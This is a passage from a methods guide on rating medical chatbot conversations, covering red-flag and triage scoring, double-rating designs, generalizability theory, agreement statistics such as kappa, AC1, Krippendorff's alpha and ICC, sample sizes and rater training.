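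Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, counted red flags separately. They tested a version of AMIE that interviews patients but leaves the diagnosis and treatment for a physician to approve. Each of the 60 cases had ten red flags to ask about. AMIE covered 64.2% of them, and two groups of human clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, so it often reached the right diagnosis without asking about every red flag.

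A missed red flag may not harm the patient in the script. Chris's heart is healthy, so a system that doesn't ask about chest pain does no harm here. But the next person with upper back pain may be having a heart attack, and the same system would miss it. Missed red flags therefore need to be counted separately from wrong triage advice.

Averages can mislead here too. If every rubric in the AI co-clinician study had one red-flag item, as Chris's does, the system earned 40 of 60 possible red-flag points across its 30 encounters. It could have done so by screening 20 patients fully and 10 not at all, or by screening 10 fully and 20 partly. The first pattern is probably more worrying, so researchers should also report how many encounters scored 0 on this item.

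Under-triage and over-triage should be counted separately because a combined accuracy figure doesn't show which way a system errs. In the video study of AMIE, the physicians rated advice about whether to see the patient in person as appropriate in 91% of cases for AMIE and 83% for the human doctors, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the remaining 9% and 17%, the advice could have missed a necessary visit or recommended an unnecessary one.

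The triage descriptions in Shah and colleagues' rubrics have a related gap. A system scores 0 for ignoring urgency or wrongly reassuring the patient, and 1 for vague advice. Neither description fits a system that confidently sends Chris to the emergency department, so raters would have to decide how to score it. *LiveMedBench* (2026), an automated test, has a category for excessive caution, which includes sending people with minor conditions to the emergency department and refusing to answer harmless questions.

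Each triage error rate should also be calculated only over the cases where that error is possible. Suppose a study has seven home-care cases, seven that need a doctor within days and six emergencies. A system can't under-triage a home-care patient, so under-triage is possible in only 13 of the 20 cases, and two under-triaged patients give a rate of 15% rather than 10%. Over-triage is possible in 14 cases, because the six emergencies are already in the most urgent category.

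*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) offers a severity scale from −2 (dangerous or materially misleading) to +2 (strong performance). It argues that researchers should report how often a system fails, because the answers clinicians prefer are not always the safer ones. Suppose chatbot A scores +2 in 90 encounters and −2 in ten, while chatbot B scores +1 in all 100. A has the higher average, at 1.6 against 1.0, even though it was dangerous or materially misleading in ten encounters. The number of −2 scores should therefore appear next to the average.

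### Mistakes that are not on the form

A rubric covers only the mistakes its writer thought of. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by inserting false medical statements into answers from established tests and leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. The existing rubrics missed clinically important errors, especially ones a rubric writer could not have predicted. Added criteria aimed at such errors caught more of them but also flagged the original answers. It is hard to tell how many of these flags were false alarms and how many marked real mistakes. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones a chatbot makes by itself.

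None of the 14 items on Chris's form would lower the system's score if it invented stethoscope findings about his chest, as happened in the AI co-clinician study.

Tu and colleagues asked their specialists to highlight any passage in the consultation or the questionnaire that was false or referred to information the patient had not given. An actor would struggle to do this from memory, particularly for a plausible detail in the middle of a long explanation, so someone with the transcript should do it. For video, Shah and colleagues suggest that systems should label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. A reader could then compare every "observed" finding with the recording.

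## When two clinicians disagree, what has differed?

Suppose one clinician gives a chatbot 65% for its conversation with Leah, the cook with the spinal infection, and another gives it 55%. If both scored the same recording, they judged it differently. But if each played Leah and scored their own conversation, the conversations themselves may have differed. One clinician may have mentioned the fever too early, or the chatbot may have asked the first clinician better questions.

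*Double-rating* means having two clinicians score the same case, which can be done in two ways. In a *second reading*, another clinician scores the same recorded encounter, so only the rater changes. In a *repeated enactment*, another clinician plays the same case in a new encounter and scores that encounter. The rater, the acting and the chatbot's replies all change, so nobody can attribute a difference in scores to judgement alone.

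### Reading the same conversation twice

In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate the social skills of three older chatbots from the same 12 transcripts. The experts disagreed most about hostility. When a chatbot gave no reply, one expert saw a technical fault and the other saw hostile behaviour. Both had read the same text, so they must have understood the criteria differently. They resolved their disagreements through discussion and wrote more detailed criteria where needed.

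A second reading of a conversation can't show how it might have gone differently. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians who wrote lists of diagnoses from SymptomAI's transcripts might have asked the users different questions. If a chatbot happens to ask Leah about fever in one recording, two readers will agree that it did, even if it wouldn't ask the next time.

### Playing the case again

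Repeating an enactment can reveal that kind of inconsistency, but the actor may be inconsistent too. Baig and colleagues filmed six parallel runs of an examination case about a woman with an ectopic pregnancy, a dangerous pregnancy outside the womb. All the actors had trained from the same guidelines, but the actor in one run volunteered details of the main complaint in all six filmed encounters, while the actors in the other five runs never did. In *The utilization of simulated patients for teaching and learning*, a pharmacy student recalls a Parkinson's disease station with two actors. Half the group saw an obvious tremor, and the other half couldn't tell what the disease was.

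Chatbots' answers to the same question also vary. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots the same 150 questions about respiratory health twice, in separate conversations (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. The rounds were about ten days apart, so unannounced updates may explain some of the changes. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports consistency of 90.0%, 83.3% and 73.3% for three chatbots, from 30 pairs of answers each. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of automated triage, a model with web search changed its answer at least once in 13 of 50 scenarios over ten runs.

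A chatbot's results from the same information can vary more than the scorer's grades. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that reviewed each patient's medicines ten times from identical information. Its results varied about five times as much as the scores from the AI program that graded it. A human grader would probably have been less consistent than that program, but the chatbot's share of the variation is clearly too large to ignore.

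### A score as a sum of parts

The regression in the AI co-clinician study had a single term for each clinician, which combined how they acted with how they scored. Splitting that term and adding one for the chatbot's luck on the day gives this sum for a single chatbot:

*score = μ + case + rater + acting + run + remainder*

*μ* is the chatbot's average score. The *run* is the effect of what the chatbot happened to say in this encounter. The *remainder* is everything else, such as a rater's mood or reaction to a particular conversation. The remainder is zero in this invented example to keep the sums simple.

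| Part | Clinician 1 plays Leah and scores | Clinician 2 scores that recording | Clinician 2 plays Leah and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's average | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Case: Leah is harder than most | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Rater: 1 is strict, 2 is lenient | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Acting: 1 gives away the fever, 2 does not | +6 | +6 | −4 |
| Run: the chatbot asks about drugs only the first time | +4 | +4 | −6 |
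| Score | 65 | 75 | 55 |

The second reading correctly shows that clinician 2 is 10 points more lenient. In the repeated enactment, clinician 2's score is 10 points lower than clinician 1's, so a researcher who had only those two scores would probably conclude that clinician 2 was stricter. If the acting and the run had lowered clinician 2's score by 10 points in total instead of 20, the differences would have cancelled out, and both clinicians would have given 65 and appeared to agree.

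### Estimating the parts with generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach developed for tests with several sources of error, estimates how much each of these parts varies over many scores, because they can't be separated in a single score. It measures that variation by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose the true variances are 25 for raters, 30 for acting, 20 for runs and 25 for the remainder. The researchers don't know these numbers, but they can collect pairs of scores for the same case and calculate half the average squared difference within the pairs. If the parts are independent, this equals the sum of the variances of whatever changed between the two scores.

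| How the researchers get two scores for one case | What changes | Half the average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians play it, and each scores their own encounter | Rater, acting, run, remainder | 100 |
| Two clinicians play it, and one reader scores both recordings | Acting, run, remainder | 75 |
| Two readers score one recording | Rater, remainder | 50 |
| The chatbot receives identical messages twice, and one reader scores both transcripts | Run, remainder | 45 |

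Subtraction then gives the size of each part. The top two rows differ only in the rater, so the rater variance is 100 − 75 = 25. The 50 for two readers is the rater variance plus the remainder, so the remainder is also 25. The run variance is 45 − 25 = 20, and the acting variance is 75 − 45 = 30. A study with only repeated enactments would give the total of 100 but no way to divide it into these parts.

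The last row is hard to achieve in a real conversation. If the chatbot asks about Leah's job first this time, a pasted reply about her temperature makes no sense. Most small studies will therefore have to leave acting and run as one combined figure, which is 50 in this example.

Medical schools have the same difficulty. *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) reports on an 18-station examination of 278 students in Mexico City. Stations accounted for 11.4% of the variation in scores. Because each station had only one examiner at each site, the researchers couldn't tell whether low scores at a station came from a hard case, a strict examiner or a confusing actor.

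Anand (2026) points out in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that if each judge scores each answer only once, researchers can't separate a judge's lasting reaction to that answer from random noise. Anand had AI judges score everything three times, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of the first reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Researchers who rerun a chatbot should check that its replies are new and not stored copies.

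Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, applied the theory to 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of chatbots on health conversations, and the physicians had marked whether each answer met a given criterion. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the other 81.8%. Strictness seems to matter more on a graded scale. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI for language teaching, it accounted for 27% to 33% of the variation when practitioners rated the test's tasks and marking criteria. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the type of scale may not be the whole explanation.

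No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so some of that 81.8% may be physicians disagreeing with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. A chatbot study could check for this with little extra work by having each reader judge a few recordings again some weeks later.

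### Two enactments, each with two readers

To separate differences in judgement from other differences, two clinicians can play each case, and two others who have not played it can score both recordings. Here are invented scores for the two earlier enactments of Leah's case with one chatbot.

| | Actor's own score | Clinician 3's reading | Clinician 4's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 plays Leah | 65 | 74 | 70 |
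| Clinician 2 plays Leah | 55 | 54 | 50 |

Clinician 4 scores both recordings 4 points lower than clinician 3 does, which suggests a small difference in severity. Both readers score the second recording 20 points lower than the first, so the conversations must have differed. Comparing the transcripts with the script can then show that clinician 1 gave away the fever. The actors' own scores are only 10 points apart because the lenient clinician happened to have the worse conversation.

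The pattern over 20 cases could show how severely each clinician scores, which a single case can't. With two chatbots, the full layout needs 80 encounters and 160 readings. At 30 minutes per encounter and 15 minutes per transcript, that is 80 hours, or a little over 13 hours for each of six clinicians. Watching and scoring a 20-minute video would take about twice as long as reading a transcript. A study without that much clinician time could use the layout for a random third of its cases and all its emergencies.

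### The ten repeated cases in the AI co-clinician study

Shah and colleagues used repeated enactment for ten of their 20 cases, with two residents playing each case. They used *Kendall's tau-b* to measure how closely the two residents agreed in ranking the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime. The statistic is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

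| What the residents scored | Form | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Rubric | 0.915 |
| History taking | Rubric | 0.878 |
| Red flags | Rubric | 0.713 |
| Clinical reasoning | Rubric | 0.552 |
| Triage | Rubric | 0.545 |
| Asking about family history | Global scale | 0.862 |
| Empathy | Global scale | 0.438 |
| Explaining clearly | Global scale | 0.144 |
| Addressing the patient's concerns | Global scale | −0.063 |

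The 0.915 is encouraging because the order of the three arms stayed mostly the same when the rater, actor and conversation changed. In the physician arm, the doctor may also have changed, since three physicians shared the work. Shah and colleagues conclude that narrow, concrete items were more reproducible than broad impressions. The family history result fits this conclusion, because it comes from the global scale but concerns something a rater can check.

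The low figures are harder to interpret. On addressing concerns, the physicians averaged 92.5% over all their encounters and GPT-Realtime 50.0%, a difference large enough for the residents to notice. The residents may have had different ideas of what addressing a concern means, or one may have voiced a worry more plainly than the other. On triage, the physicians and AI co-clinician had the same average, so two careful residents could easily have ranked them in opposite orders.

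A high tau can also be misleading, because tau compares only the order of the arms. Suppose one resident gives the three arms 90%, 70% and 35% for red flags, and another gives them 70%, 50% and 15%. Tau is 1 because the rankings are identical, yet the residents differ by 20 points on every score. If the hospital requires 80%, the physicians, who scored 90% and 70%, pass with the first resident and fail with the second. The three arms were so far apart on the total score that raters can disagree a good deal about each encounter and still put the arms in the same order.

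Shah and colleagues recorded the encounters, so they could still find out how much of the disagreement came from judgement. Residents could swap recordings of the ten repeated cases and score each other's.

### Babylon's three judges

Baker and colleagues came close to a second reading by having three doctors rate the same lists of diagnoses as poor, okay, good or excellent. The doctors did not know which lists came from the symptom checker. The table shows how many lists each doctor rated "okay" or better.

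| | Symptom checker | Range for the seven doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 83.0% | 78.2% to 97.9% |
| Judge 2 | 52.0% | 76.9% to 93.8% |
| Judge 3 | 53.0% | 51.3% to 82.4% |

Judges 2 and 3 gave the checker almost the same mark, apparently for different reasons. Judge 3 marked everyone severely, and the checker still fell within the doctors' range. Judge 2 was about as generous to the doctors as Judge 1, but scored the checker far below the lowest-scoring doctor. Correcting for severity would help with Judge 3 but not with Judge 2, who seems to have disliked the kind of list the checker produced, perhaps because of its length. Baker and colleagues note that a judge can also misjudge the case, and that there is probably no single correct list to compare with.

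More cases would not remove a preference like Judge 2's, because the same doctor would bring it to every case. Anand shows this problem with AI judges scoring chatbots' answers to general questions. On MT-Bench, a widely used set, no number of questions would make one judge's scores reliable by the usual standard, because each extra question repeats the same preference. Adding judges helps, and so does asking which of two answers is better instead of scoring each alone, although in those comparisons a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Clinicians may behave differently from AI judges.

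The doctors who set the limits for acceptable triage also disagreed.

| Who set the limits | Safe: checker | Safe: doctors' average | Within both limits: checker | Within both limits: doctors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 97.0% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| GP 1 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 74.0% | 83.5% |
| GP 2 | 81.0% | 75.3% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| GP 3 | 90.0% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

The checker gave the same advice to the same 100 patients throughout, but the number it under-triaged ranged from 3 to 19 depending on whose limits were used. Its lead over the doctors on safety varied less, from 0.8 to 5.7 points. Its rate of staying within both limits was 9.5 points below the doctors' when GP 1 set the limits and 3.5 points above theirs when GP 2 did.

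### Average, adjudicate or report

Averaging two raters' scores works well for differences of degree but badly for decisions about safety. If one rater gives an explanation 3 out of 5 and another gives it 4, 3.5 is a fair summary. But suppose a chatbot tells Leah to see a doctor tomorrow. One rater thinks this is fine and gives 2 points for triage, while another thinks the delay could paralyse her and gives 0. The average, 1 point, is the rubric's score for vague advice, which neither rater thinks Leah received.

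*Adjudication* means settling a disagreement by discussion or by asking a third clinician. Xiao and colleagues decided in advance which disagreements would go to a senior respiratory physician. A third clinician can settle questions of fact, such as whether the chatbot asked about fever, by checking the transcript. On a matter of opinion, a third clinician only creates a majority, and in a discussion a junior doctor may give way. Researchers should keep the original scores and calculate agreement from those, as *Large language models for late-life depression* does, because agreement would appear perfect in every study if it were calculated after adjudication.

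If competent doctors still disagree once they have the same facts, reporting the range is more honest. For Babylon's checker, the share of advice that was safe ranged from 81% to 97%, depending on which doctor set the limits. Borgohain and Mariathas also favour keeping every rater's answer, so that readers can tell whether a chatbot was wrong or matched a minority of physicians.

However, clinicians can disagree even when the medicine is clear. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was unclear, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was ambiguous and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so they are a weak guide to any single case, and it helps to ask each rater for a one-line reason. If a rater writes that Leah never said how high her temperature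 was, the actor or the script needs correcting. If the raters cite different guidelines on how long a patient like her can safely wait, the disagreement belongs in the results.

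## Which agreement statistic should be reported, and from how many cases?

The choice of agreement statistic can change a study's conclusion about how well its raters agreed. In *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), two physicians rated the quality of the same 20 conversations, in which a chatbot explained hospital discharge instructions to a simulated patient. Their agreement was 0.87 by one statistic and 0.21 by another, where 1 is perfect agreement on both. The first statistic reflects how close the physicians' scores were, and the second reflects how similarly they ranked the conversations.

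For a yes-or-no judgement about safety, researchers should publish the full table showing how often the raters gave each combination of answers. Readers can calculate any of the usual agreement statistics from the table, but usually can't recover the table from one statistic.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of conversations to which the raters gave the same answer. With more than two raters, researchers also have to say whether they counted agreement among all the raters or between pairs of them. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied 90 conversations between chatbots and users simulated by language models, many of them at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. All three gave the same rating 75%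 of the time, and pairs of clinicians agreed 83% of the time.

Raters can also agree often by chance. In *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), expert reviewers agreed 94% of the time on whether summaries of published case reports were faithful to the originals, but they rejected fewer than 5% of the summaries. Two reviewers who each rejected 5% at random would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so much of the 94% could be due to chance.

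*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to conversations at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance. If two raters each call half the conversations unsafe, chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 92% of the conversations, kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.84.

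Percent agreement and kappa can rank the same sets of ratings differently. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked language models' answers as correct or incorrect. On average, two physicians agreed on 84% of answers, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed on 89% of answers from the small model Gemma 3 4B, with a kappa of 0.62, but on only 83% from the larger Gemma 3 27B, with a kappa of 0.66. The small model was right just 13.6% of the time, so physicians who marked most of its answers incorrect would often agree by chance.

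### When unsafe conversations are rare

Safety ratings take this problem to an extreme. Suppose two raters read the same 50 conversations.

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 46 | 2 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 2 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 46 of 50 cases, or 92%. Each rater says "safe" 96% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.923. This is slightly higher than the observed agreement of 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923) = −0.04.

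The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed *AC1* for such cases. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only when a case is hard, so most agreement on easy cases is not luck. With two possible answers, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "unsafe" answers. Here chance agreement is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.077, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.077) ÷ (1 − 0.077) = 0.91.

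The two statistics therefore differ only in how much agreement they put down to luck, 92.3% or 7.7%. Neither concerns the question that matters most, whether a rater would notice a dangerous conversation. A more direct measure is *agreement on unsafe cases*:

*2 × (both say unsafe) ÷ (all "unsafe" answers from both raters)*

This statistic is the chance that when one rater calls a conversation unsafe, the other does too. It is 0 out of 4 in the table above. The next table compares that result with three other possible outcomes.

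| Outcome in 50 conversations | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe 46, one rater unsafe 2 + 2, both unsafe 0 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0% |
| Both safe 45, one rater unsafe 2 + 2, both unsafe 1 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both safe 23, one rater unsafe 2 + 2, both unsafe 23 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |
| Rater A calls 2 unsafe, rater B calls everything safe | 96% | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0% |

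A single conversation moves kappa from −0.04 to 0.29, so kappa is unstable when unsafe answers are this rare. AC1 is stable, but it hardly changes when both raters agree that an answer is unsafe. In the last row, rater B could have marked all 50 conversations "safe" without reading them, and both percent agreement and AC1 would still rise.

Even the full table can't show whether the raters were right. The four conversations that only one rater flagged may all have been dangerous, in which case each rater missed half of them, or the warnings may all have been false alarms. Some of the 46 conversations that both raters called safe may also have been dangerous.

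A kappa near zero can come from lopsided data or from real disagreement between raters. In *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health*, Maw, Lupi and colleagues (2026) had a social worker play 27 patients in conversation with a chatbot that asks about needs such as housing and food. A social worker, a nurse practitioner and a physician then rated every conversation on ten yes-or-no items.

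With three or more raters, researchers can use *Fleiss' kappa*. Observed agreement is then the share of matching pairs of answers, and chance agreement is calculated from all the raters' answers pooled together. Kappa can be similar for two questions even when raters agree far more often on one than on the other. On respectful communication, 80 of the 81 answers were favourable, and Fleiss' kappa works out at −0.01. On safety it was −0.04, but the nurse practitioner approved 15 conversations, the social worker 16 and the physician 25, and the published figures imply that all three agreed on only 9 of the 27.

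The paper reports "percent agreement" on safety as 69%, but this matches the share of favourable answers (56 of 81). Pairs of raters agreed only about 56% of the time. A full table of the ratings would have prevented the confusion.

Kappa can be high even for rare events if raters pick out the same ones. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians rated 252 chatbot answers to questions about diabetic kidney disease. A majority of the clinicians called only 30 answers potentially unsafe, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.85.

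A study should therefore publish the table, percent agreement, and agreement on unsafe cases, along with the number of unsafe answers used to calculate that last figure. It can also report kappa or AC1, but should choose between them before seeing the results.

### Scores on a scale

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a rubric from 0 to 2, it makes no difference whether the second rater gives 1 or 0 when the first gives 2. *Weighted kappa* counts near misses less heavily:

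*weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)*

With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one, rather than twice as much as it would with linear weights. The two can give quite different results, so researchers should state which they used.

*AC2* is AC1 with the same kind of partial credit, and the 0.87 in DischargeBench is an AC2. On a scale from 1 to 5 with quadratic weights, two scores one point apart earn 94% of full credit. One physician gave almost every conversation a 5 for clarity, and the other scored about a point lower. Their scores for clarity and clinical relevance were identical in only 40% to 55% of conversations but within a point in 85% to 90%, so AC2 was high.

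The 0.21 is *Spearman's rho*, a correlation between two rankings, averaged over the four qualities the physicians rated. A physician who gives nearly every conversation a 5 has barely ranked them, and rho was close to zero for clarity and clinical relevance. The 95% confidence interval for the average ran from −0.09 to 0.49, so 20 conversations were too few to show whether the physicians ranked them alike.

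The 0.87 supports the modest conclusion that both physicians thought the conversations were generally good. The 0.21 is more relevant to picking out the worst conversations or deciding which of two similar chatbots is better.

*Kendall's tau-b*, which Shah and colleagues used for the AI co-clinician study, also compares rankings, and allows for ties:

*tau-b = (C − D) ÷ √((n − t₁)(n − t₂))*

*n* is the number of pairs of arms, *C* is the number that both raters put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. *t₁* and *t₂* are the numbers of pairs that the first and second raters scored equally. Suppose one resident gives three arms 90%, 70% and 35%, and another gives them 70%, 50% and 50%. The residents agree on the order of two of the three pairs, and the second resident scores the arms in the remaining pair equally, so tau-b is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = 0.82. With only three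 arms in a case, swapping two adjacent arms in one rater's ranking would cut tau-b from 1 to 0.33, so researchers need to average it over many cases.

### Several raters and missing scores

*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters, with missing scores, and with either categories or scales:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

In the suicide-risk study, pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons. The clinicians used four categories, and shuffling all their ratings at random would have produced about 975 disagreements. Alpha is therefore 1 − 229 ÷ 975 = 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82. This alpha is above the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues had set as their standard for reliable agreement.

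In 63 of the 229 remaining disagreements, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another saw a high potential for harm. This was the most common kind of disagreement, and readers could not tell this from an alpha of 0.77.

Bentley and colleagues also had four language models rate the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha with the clinicians' consensus, at 0.82, but it recognised only 77.4% of the behaviour the clinicians considered potentially harmful, the lowest share of the four. GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and recognised 84.9%. These differences are small, but the model with the highest alpha still missed the most potentially harmful behaviour, so alpha alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a rater.

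For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations:

*ICC = conversation variance ÷ (conversation variance + rater variance + remainder)*

If the variance between conversations is 150 and the other two variances are 25 each, the ICC is 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75. If the conversations had been about equally good, with a variance of 10, the same raters would have an ICC of 10 ÷ 60 = 0.17. A low ICC can therefore occur because the conversations were similar in quality, even if the raters were careful.

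Averaging several raters' scores raises the ICC. If one rater's ICC is *r*, the ICC for the average of *k* raters is:

*k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

In the kidney disease study, the ICC for accuracy was 0.647 for one rater. For the average of five, the formula gives 5 × 0.647 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 0.902, the value that Yu and colleagues report. The ICC would have been 0.79 for the average of two raters and 0.85 for three.

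Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different scores. Yu and colleagues compared chatbots using the average of five raters' scores, so the 0.902 applies to their results. A study in which one clinician scores each conversation should report the single-rater figure, even if several clinicians scored a sample to measure agreement.

| Statistic | Data it suits | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
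| Percent agreement | Categories, any number of raters | How often did raters give the same answer? |
| Agreement on unsafe cases | Yes-or-no safety ratings from two raters | When one rater sees a danger, how often does the other? |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two raters | How much better than chance did they agree? |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scores such as 0 to 2, two raters | The same, with near misses counted less heavily |
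| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, three or more raters for every conversation | How much better than chance did pairs of raters agree? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or scores, any number of raters, gaps allowed | How much less did raters disagree than chance would produce? |
| AC1 | Categories, one of them very common | How much better than chance did raters agree, if they guess only on hard cases? |
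| AC2 | Ordered scores bunched at one end | The same, with near misses counted less heavily |
| ICC, one rater | Numerical scores | How well does one rater's score separate good conversations from bad ones? |
| ICC, average of several | Numerical scores that the study averages | How well does the average score separate them? |
| Kendall's tau-b | Rankings, or scores with ties | Did two raters put the arms in the same order? |

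### How many conversations to double-rate

Agreement in a small sample can be far from what the same raters would reach over many more conversations. The *Wilson interval* gives a plausible range for a percentage and works reasonably well in small samples:

*(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the observed agreement, *n* is the number of conversations and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If two raters agree on 8 of 10 conversations, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. If they agree on 24 of 30, it runs from about 63% to 90%. Agreement is 80% both times, but the interval from 10 conversations is wide enough to include both excellent agreement and agreement only half the time.

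In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), physicians compared diagnostic discussions written by an AI system, CaBot, with ones written by human experts. Nobody played a patient. Of the 27 cases scored, only four were scored by two physicians. Even if the two ratings had matched in all four, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) for the agreement rate would run from 51% to 100%.

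To plan a study, researchers can start from the precision they want. For a reasonably large sample, the margin of error *d* on each side is about:

*d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)*

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives:

*n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²*

If researchers expect 80% agreement and want a margin of error of 10 percentage points, they need 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 conversations.

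| Expected agreement | Margin of 15 points | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36 | 81 | 323 |
| 80% | 28 | 62 | 246 |
| 90% | 16 | 35 | 139 |

The smallest numbers are rough, because the simple formula is less accurate in small samples. Halving the margin takes four times as many conversations, and tripling the conversations should divide it by about 1.7. Bentley and colleagues' results followed this pattern fairly closely. Their interval for alpha was 0.18 wide after 30 conversations (0.71 to 0.89) and 0.11 wide after 90 (0.71 to 0.82), compared with a predicted 0.10.

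Kappa needs a larger sample than percent agreement for the same margin of error, because its formula divides by one minus chance agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, a margin of 10 points on percent agreement becomes 0.20 on kappa, and reducing it to 0.10 takes 246 conversations instead of 62. This conversion fails when one answer is rare. Researchers can then use a *bootstrap*, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the study's conversations, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic each time.

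Sample size should be counted in conversations, and resampling should draw whole conversations. Thirty conversations scored on 14 items produce 420 pairs of scores, but these are not independent, just as the 306 answers in the Dhaka survey are not. Treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow. If several conversations come from the same case, it is safer to resample whole cases. Philipp and colleagues note that their intervals cover uncertainty from the sampling of questions but treat the ten physicians as fixed.

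For a study of 100 conversations, it makes sense to double-rate all of them. At 15 minutes per transcript, the second ratings take 25 hours, or two and a half hours for each of ten clinicians, and give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points if agreement is 80%. Double-rating only 62 would save less than ten hours.

That still leaves few unsafe conversations. If each rater calls 4% of conversations unsafe, each will flag about four in 100 and would have to read about 750 to flag 30. Researchers with a large collection can instead give a second rater every conversation that the first called unsafe, mixed with a random sample of the rest, without revealing which is which.

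Jang and colleagues did something similar with 80 medical statements by chatbots, selected to include many that an AI judge had called harmful. Most of the physicians agreed with the judge on 17 of 35 such statements. They also found 4 harmful statements among 30 that the judge had considered appropriate, which a review of only the flagged statements would have missed. Because the sample was selected this way, its overall agreement rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations, and researchers should report agreement separately for statements the judge called harmful and those it considered appropriate.

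### What rater training does

Training gives raters a common idea of what each score means. Before the kidney disease study, Yu and colleagues' five raters had a 90-minute session on the definitions. Two days later, they practised on 30 answers to other questions and discussed any on which their safety ratings differed or their accuracy scores were at least two points apart. They then rated the 252 study answers alone, and the researchers kept every disagreement.

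The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study had written guidelines but no practice session or discussion. Their average kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.85 for safety in the kidney study. Training may explain part of that gap, but so may differences in the questions, the raters and the version of kappa. Neither study compared trained with untrained raters. Even with training, the single-rater ICC for empathy in the kidney study was only 0.55.

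Agreement between raters can fall again after training. Bentley and colleagues checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 and 0.77 for all 90, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers note that they can't tell whether alpha would have fallen further without the checks.

Practice will not help raters if the scoring form is unclear. Maw and colleagues designed their chatbot to stop and alert staff in an emergency, but the raters expected it to ask more questions first. The team had to decide what the chatbot was for, and renamed the safety item to cover only whether the chatbot recognised emergencies.

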